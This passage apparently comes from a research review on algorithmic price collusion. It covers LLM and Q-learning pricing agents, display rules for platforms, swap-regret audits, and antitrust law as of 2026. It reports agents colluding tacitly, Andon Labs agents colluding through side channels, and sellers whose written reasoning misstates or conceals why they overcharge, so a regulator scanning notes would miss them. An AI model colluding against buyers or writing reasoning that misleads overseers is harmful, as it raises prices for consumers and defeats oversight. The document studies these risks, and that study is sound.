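If high prices depend on retaliation, they should disappear when sellers care only about the present. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted sellers fit this prediction, although their instructions may simply have prompted a textbook answer. When Fish and colleagues changed P2 to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. This is a weaker test because the wording doesn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit.

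Lee's opening prices show that language models can charge far more than the Nash price before any interaction. The sellers knew only their cost, the number of firms and the permitted range of 0 to 5, so their opening price of 3.00 may have been only a guess. But opening guesses cannot explain every case. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) started sellers based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B within 0.05 of the Nash price, and they still showed what the paper calls tacit collusion over 300 rounds.

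Evidence of retaliation is mixed. Fish and colleagues found that when a rival cut its price by 0.10, a P1 seller's next price was about 0.01 lower. If the rival kept its price down, the response would build to about 0.02. They consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. However, the demand formula implies that a seller that always gave its best reply would cut its price by about 0.04 without intending to punish anyone. In Lee's markets, after round 30, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five. Such weak retaliation would not deter a rival that noticed it, which suggests that prices often stay high because these sellers stop adjusting them.

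### Does the written reasoning explain the prices?

Unlike a Q-learner, which leaves only a table of numbers, sellers built on language models write down their reasons, and researchers can edit them. Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of their experiment and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affect prices, but a single sentence accounts for a small part of the overcharge.

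The reasons agents give can also be badly wrong. In four of Lee's runs, Gemini sellers kept their price at 3.00, earning less than half their Nash profit, and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT sellers charged the most when competing among themselves, yet words such as "collude" and "cooperate" almost never appeared in their notes, so a regulator searching the notes for signs of collusion would have missed these sellers. The DeepSeek sellers that started near the Nash price kept no planning notes.

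Bichler and colleagues show that a seller's reasoning depends partly on the information it receives. When sellers received full price histories that included the rival's prices, 96 to 99 percent of their written explanations discussed the rival's behaviour, compared with 3 to 6 percent when they received summaries of their own results. Hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history also lowered prices more than any other single change. Asking sellers for a set of probabilities instead of one price made little difference by itself.

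### What the experiments cannot show about deployed systems

Language models avoid one objection to the Q-learning experiments, that prices take too long to rise. Most of Lee's runs that settled did so within about 30 rounds, or a month if prices change daily. But the language-model experiments still use simple markets with one product per seller and, in most cases, constant demand. They also let the model set every price without human approval.

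The prompts and data that models receive can determine whether prices are high, but firms rarely disclose either. Lee doesn't expect the ranking of the four models to last, and results from the cheapest models, which do little or no reasoning, may not hold for more capable ones. Models may also be too familiar with the test market. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that published research on collusion, including their own, influences how later models set prices.

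Real agents may also be able to communicate in ways these experiments exclude. *Vending-Bench Arena*, a simulation built by the company Andon Labs, allows such communication. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a typical setup in which four agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year, set their own prices and can email one another. Their instructions neither encourage nor forbid collusion. Fish and colleagues report that agents in an Andon Labs experiment colluded through the other means of communication they had.

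Evidence from real deployments is very limited. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines whose language-model agents choose the stock and prices, but the machines are in different companies' offices and provide little evidence about competition. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the adopters of generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues note that such uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so nobody can yet compare prices before and after adoption, as researchers did for German petrol stations.

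## What can designers, platforms and regulators do?

Learning sellers can overcharge because their demand estimates are biased, their profit estimates are out of date, they punish price cuts, or one leads and the other follows. A remedy for one of these problems may leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Changing how a program learns

A designer can remove the omitted-variable bias by adding rivals' prices to the demand estimate. The designer can also keep the program's profit estimates from going stale by having it update them for prices it did not charge. In simulations by Asker and colleagues, this brought prices down to the Nash level.

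Both changes require data on rivals, but a remedy for retaliation might restrict access to those data. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* finds that when sellers change their prices at different times, high prices depend strongly on which data the programs use. The paper presents this as support for restricting those data, as the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke proposed in 2017. A seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond directly to a cut, but it also cannot include that price in its demand estimate, so the omitted-variable bias can return. Hiding rivals' prices is therefore risky unless retaliation is known to be the cause of high prices.

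Continuing to experiment helps when a seller has no data on rivals, as long as its experiments are independent of theirs. A supplier with many clients in one market could draw each client's test prices separately and at different times. Marketplaces that limit how often sellers update their prices could also stagger the updates.

Designers can test a finished program against copies of itself and against unfamiliar rivals. A program that charges 5 against its copy and 3.40 against an unfamiliar rival is dangerous mainly when competitors buy the same product. Collina and colleagues argue that tests in which every seller is an AI agent can miss what happens in real markets, where some people still set prices by hand.

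Designers work for sellers, whose incentives are mixed. Each seller gains from having a more accurate program than its rival, but if both programs become accurate, both sellers lose the profit from overcharging. Buyers therefore cannot count on designers to fix the problem voluntarily.

### Choosing which sellers buyers see

Online marketplaces decide which offers buyers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) studied two display rules that reward low prices. Under the simple rule, buyers see only the cheapest sellers. Under the dynamic rule, the seller that wins the display keeps it in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

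Suppose two sellers charge 1.90 and the margin is 0.30. If one cuts its price to 1.85, it wins the display and keeps it until its rival charges less than 1.55. The rival gains nothing by matching the cut, so retaliating is expensive. Johnson and colleagues proved that with a large enough margin, sellers that do not randomise cannot sustain any price above cost, however patient they are.

Both rules leave buyers with fewer products to choose from. In theory, buyers still gain from the simple rule if sellers compete and the platform displays more than about 37 percent of them. If the sellers form a cartel that survives the rule, prices fall too little to make up for the lost variety.

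The researchers then simulated two Q-learners in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues used. Without a display rule, these sellers charged 1.68 on average, compared with a Nash price of 1.47. The researchers also simulated a second market, in which the products were closer substitutes. The platform applied its rule to a share of buyers and showed both products to the rest. The table gives results for sellers with a discount factor of 0.95. For the dynamic rule, it shows results when the rule applied to the share of buyers that benefited buyers most. Buyers' surplus is the value of their purchases minus what they pay.

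| Products and display rule | Buyers covered | Change in price | Change in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, simple rule | 100% | −7% | −7% |
| Standard, dynamic rule | 96% | −18% | +25% |
| Close substitutes, simple rule | 100% | −8% | +35% |
| Close substitutes, dynamic rule | 99% | −15% | +75% |

When the dynamic rule covered every buyer, much of the gain disappeared. A seller without the display then sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so it could not learn from its sales that a lower price would help. Programs that could see which seller held the display did better, and buyers' surplus rose by as much as 50 percent with standard products. A platform that adopts such a rule should therefore explain it to sellers.

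The results also depend on how the sellers learn. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how quickly experimentation faded, with the rule covering 70 percent of buyers. With standard products, the dynamic rule helped buyers in 68 percent of the combinations and the simple rule in 13 percent. With three sellers, the shares were 98 percent and zero. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) again conclude that large gains may require rules that depend on past prices and treat sellers unequally. A drawback of the unequal treatment is that a newcomer only slightly cheaper than the displayed seller stays hidden.

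A platform can also learn its display rule. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), the platform sees posted prices but not sellers' costs and must commit to one rule before the sellers adapt to it. It faces the same choice between lower prices and more variety.

Platforms that take a share of revenue may not want lower prices. When products are standard and the dynamic rule covers 70 percent of buyers, revenue would hold steady only if each 1 percent rise in buyers' surplus attracted 2 percent more buyers. With close substitutes, 0.3 percent more buyers would be enough. Platforms are therefore more likely to adopt the rule voluntarily where products are similar.

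### Auditing sellers for swap regret

A regulator could inspect a program's source code or test it with artificial data. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that either would work well. Inspecting code requires experts, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Tests cover only a small share of the situations a program will encounter, and a firm could design its program to behave well during them, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

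One proposal is to audit the prices that a seller actually charged. The auditor estimates the seller's swap regret, which is how much it could have gained by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. If both sellers in the duopoly charge 5, each could gain 3.1 per round by charging 3.75 instead, so both fail the audit. They pass if both charge 3.33, because neither could gain by changing its price. The result is the same whether the high price came from a biased estimate, an outdated one or fear of retaliation, so the audit can flag sellers even if their programs learned separately.

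For each round, the auditor needs the program's probability of choosing each possible price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold. The auditor does not need rivals' prices or the demand equation. To estimate sales at other prices, the auditor gives more weight to sales at prices the program rarely chose, much as the Exp3 algorithm does. This works only if the program occasionally tries every price. Hartline and colleagues show how to add a small share of random prices to an existing program. This experimentation can make a seller auditable as well as improve learning.

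The audit needs a lot of data. Consider a seller with five possible prices that sells at most one unit per round and tries each price at least 2 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, the seller would need about 360 million rounds to reduce the test's margin of error to 5 percent of the highest price, according to the formula for that margin. At one price per minute, that is almost 700 years. Even a seller that chose all five prices equally often would need about 5 million rounds. Since a seller cannot pass while the margin of error is large, this version of the test suits only firms with huge numbers of transactions.

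*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that sellers try every price. For untried prices, the auditor assumes the highest regret that the data allow. A seller can then avoid clearly unprofitable prices, but it may still fail the audit if it never tests a price that could have earned more.

An audit for external regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned from the best single price, would be easier to pass, but sellers could exploit it. Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example in which two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in equilibrium. Seller 2 charges 0.66 instead. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 1 would not have earned more from any single price, but it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged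 0.66. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also recommends that regulators require swap regret to vanish over time.

Passing the audit shows only that a seller's prices make sense for some cost that the auditor considers possible. In the duopoly, charging 5 against a rival that also charges 5 is the best reply for a seller with a unit cost of 2.5, so the monopoly price passes if the auditor cannot rule out that cost. Even if the auditor knows that costs are at most 1, both sellers can charge 4 and pass. When Hartline, Wang and Zhang audited simulated Q-learners, overcharging sellers had high estimated regret if the auditor knew their cost fairly precisely, but low estimated regret if the auditor allowed for much higher costs. They suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market.

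Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner proposed a way to prevent regret instead of measuring it afterwards. As Hartline and colleagues describe it, each seller would attach a "pricing wrapper" to its program, a second program that monitors the first and ensures that the two together meet a no-regret standard.

### How many sellers must comply?

Prices may not fall if only one seller passes a swap-regret audit. Maiti and colleagues' results, described earlier, imply that in a winner-takes-all market with two sellers, low prices are guaranteed only if both sellers pass. Hartline and colleagues propose requiring every seller to pass.

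Collina and colleagues studied cartels of programs in which some sellers switch to no-regret learning. Their results show what partial compliance could achieve in the same kind of market. Suppose ten sellers all charge the monopoly price of 1, and each threatens to charge 0.10 forever if anyone undercuts. If one seller switches, it soon undercuts the others, they carry out the threat, and the price settles just below 0.10. More elaborate threats can keep the price at about 0.33, the limit given earlier for ten sellers.

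That limit holds if the least profitable seller switches, and it falls to about 0.10 with fifty sellers. But if the most profitable seller switches, the price can remain close to the monopoly level in a market of any size. This can happen when the other sellers threaten one another more severely than they threaten the most profitable one. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators audit less profitable sellers too, instead of concentrating on the leaders.

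If regulators cannot choose which sellers switch to no-regret learning, they need five such sellers to be sure of a price below a tenth of the monopoly level. This holds only after long learning and where the cheapest seller wins every buyer. The limits for a single no-regret seller also assume that the other sellers' programs do not adapt to it. But firms would probably know if a regulator audited only one of their competitors, which weakens the case for auditing a single seller.

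### The gap in cartel law

A violation of the main US cartel law, the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices, but only with further evidence that the firms did not act independently. EU law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement, but it lets each firm adapt to what it sees its rivals do. Two sellers with separate programs, no shared data and no communication may therefore overcharge without breaking either law.

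The courts had a practical reason for this limit. In a 1988 ruling, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how a court could order a company to set prices without considering how its rivals would probably respond. Although a manager could hardly follow such an order, a pricing program can. A swap-regret audit checks for nearly this behaviour, because it compares each price with the best reply to the prices rivals actually charged. But naive learners already ignore their rivals' reactions, and many still overcharge. Those that do would fail the audit because they optimised badly, whatever their owners intended.

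### Shared data and shared software in late 2026

American authorities have concentrated on sellers that pool data or use the same pricing service. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's review of recent cases, *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City hotels in July 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common platform, knew their competitors did the same, and followed the platform's recommendations very often. The court ruled that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed, but did not decide whether the hotels had broken the law.

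In September, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, advised companies that use pricing tools to "know what data go in" and where the outputs go. They should also check whether the tool pools competitors' non-public information. A program that learns only from its owner's sales and public prices would raise none of these concerns, even if it charged the monopoly price.

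The Justice Department sued RealPage, the supplier of rent-setting software, in 2024. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' non-public data to recommend rents, and would let it train on such data only if they were at least a year old. By late 2026 the department had proposed another consent decree with a large landlord. Morrison Foerster reports that a federal court allowed a group of state attorneys general to pursue their claims against RealPage and three landlords, and that the District of Columbia secured further settlements in its own case. *McDonald’s Lawsuit Joins Widespread Legal Challenges to AI Pricing Algorithms* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in October a federal antitrust suit against McDonald's extended these disputes to the restaurant business.

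California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers tools that two or more firms use and that rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using these tools in a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt their recommended prices. New York's law covers software that coordinates rents among residential landlords. A US Senate bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025, went to committee in January of that year.

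| Measure | Shared data or software | Separate learners |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act | Covered if there is an agreement | Not covered without an agreement |
| Proposed RealPage settlement | Covers RealPage's use of competitors' non-public data | Not covered |
| California law | Covers common tools that use competitors' data | Not covered |
| New York law | Covers coordination of residential rents | Not covered |
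| Swap-regret audits (proposed) | Covered if prices leave regret | Covered if prices leave regret |

In France, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) examines competition among suppliers of AI agents. It reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the global market for agents in May 2026. If sellers come to rely on such agents for pricing, many competitors could be using the same underlying model without having agreed to. The opinion is advisory and imposes no rules on sellers' prices.

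### Could a ban on sharing information backfire?

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that regulators should not try to suppress all information passing between algorithms, because good learners inevitably pick up useful information from one another's behaviour.

Their argument starts from a learner with three options. For the first half of the game, option A earns 0.5 per round and option B loses 1. For the second half, A loses 1 and B earns 1. Option C always earns zero. No single option averages more than zero over the whole game, but a learner without swap regret must average at least 0.25. It can do this only because its choices follow the changes in its surroundings. Hartline and colleagues prove that in some games, the same thing happens when the surroundings are another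 learner that gradually changes its behaviour. A rule that forbade programs to gain from information about such changes would therefore exclude the learners that pass a swap-regret audit.

The proof uses specially constructed games rather than pricing markets, and the researchers acknowledge that these games may not be representative. The argument is strong against requiring algorithms to be completely independent, but much weaker against rules on pooled private data, because a seller does not need such data to learn from its own sales. Hartline and colleagues favour closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information. They describe the California and New York laws as bans on algorithms, but both laws are narrower than that.

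### The case against intervention

Pricing programs can benefit buyers, as they did American renters during the 2008–2010 downturn, and broad restrictions would remove those benefits. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated sellers used Q-learning to choose their prices and advertising bids. They settled on prices below the competitive level, because lower prices raised total demand on the platform and therefore both sellers' profits. Consistent with this, in data from an actual marketplace, wider use of algorithmic pricing was associated with lower prices where buyers found it hard to search.

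Hartline and colleagues criticise San Francisco's 2024 ordinance on rent-setting software for ruling out programs that promote competition. They describe it as a ban on any algorithmic rent-setting, but it prohibits only tools that use competitors' non-public data. Their objection would apply more strongly to a complete ban.

Audits could also penalise sellers that have done nothing wrong. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that a seller can fail their test without colluding, but they consider the requirement fair because algorithms that can pass it already exist. That defence is less convincing for a small shop with too few sales to show that it passes. It is also weaker for petrol stations, because the test assumes that a seller's cost stays fixed and their wholesale costs change constantly.

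A strict audit could fail sellers whose prices are low. As calculated earlier, two sellers in the duopoly that each want to beat the other's profit may charge 2.86, well below the Nash price. Each could earn about 0.26 more per round by raising its price to 3.21, so each has swap regret. A regulator could avoid failing such sellers by counting only the profit a seller could have gained by lowering its price.
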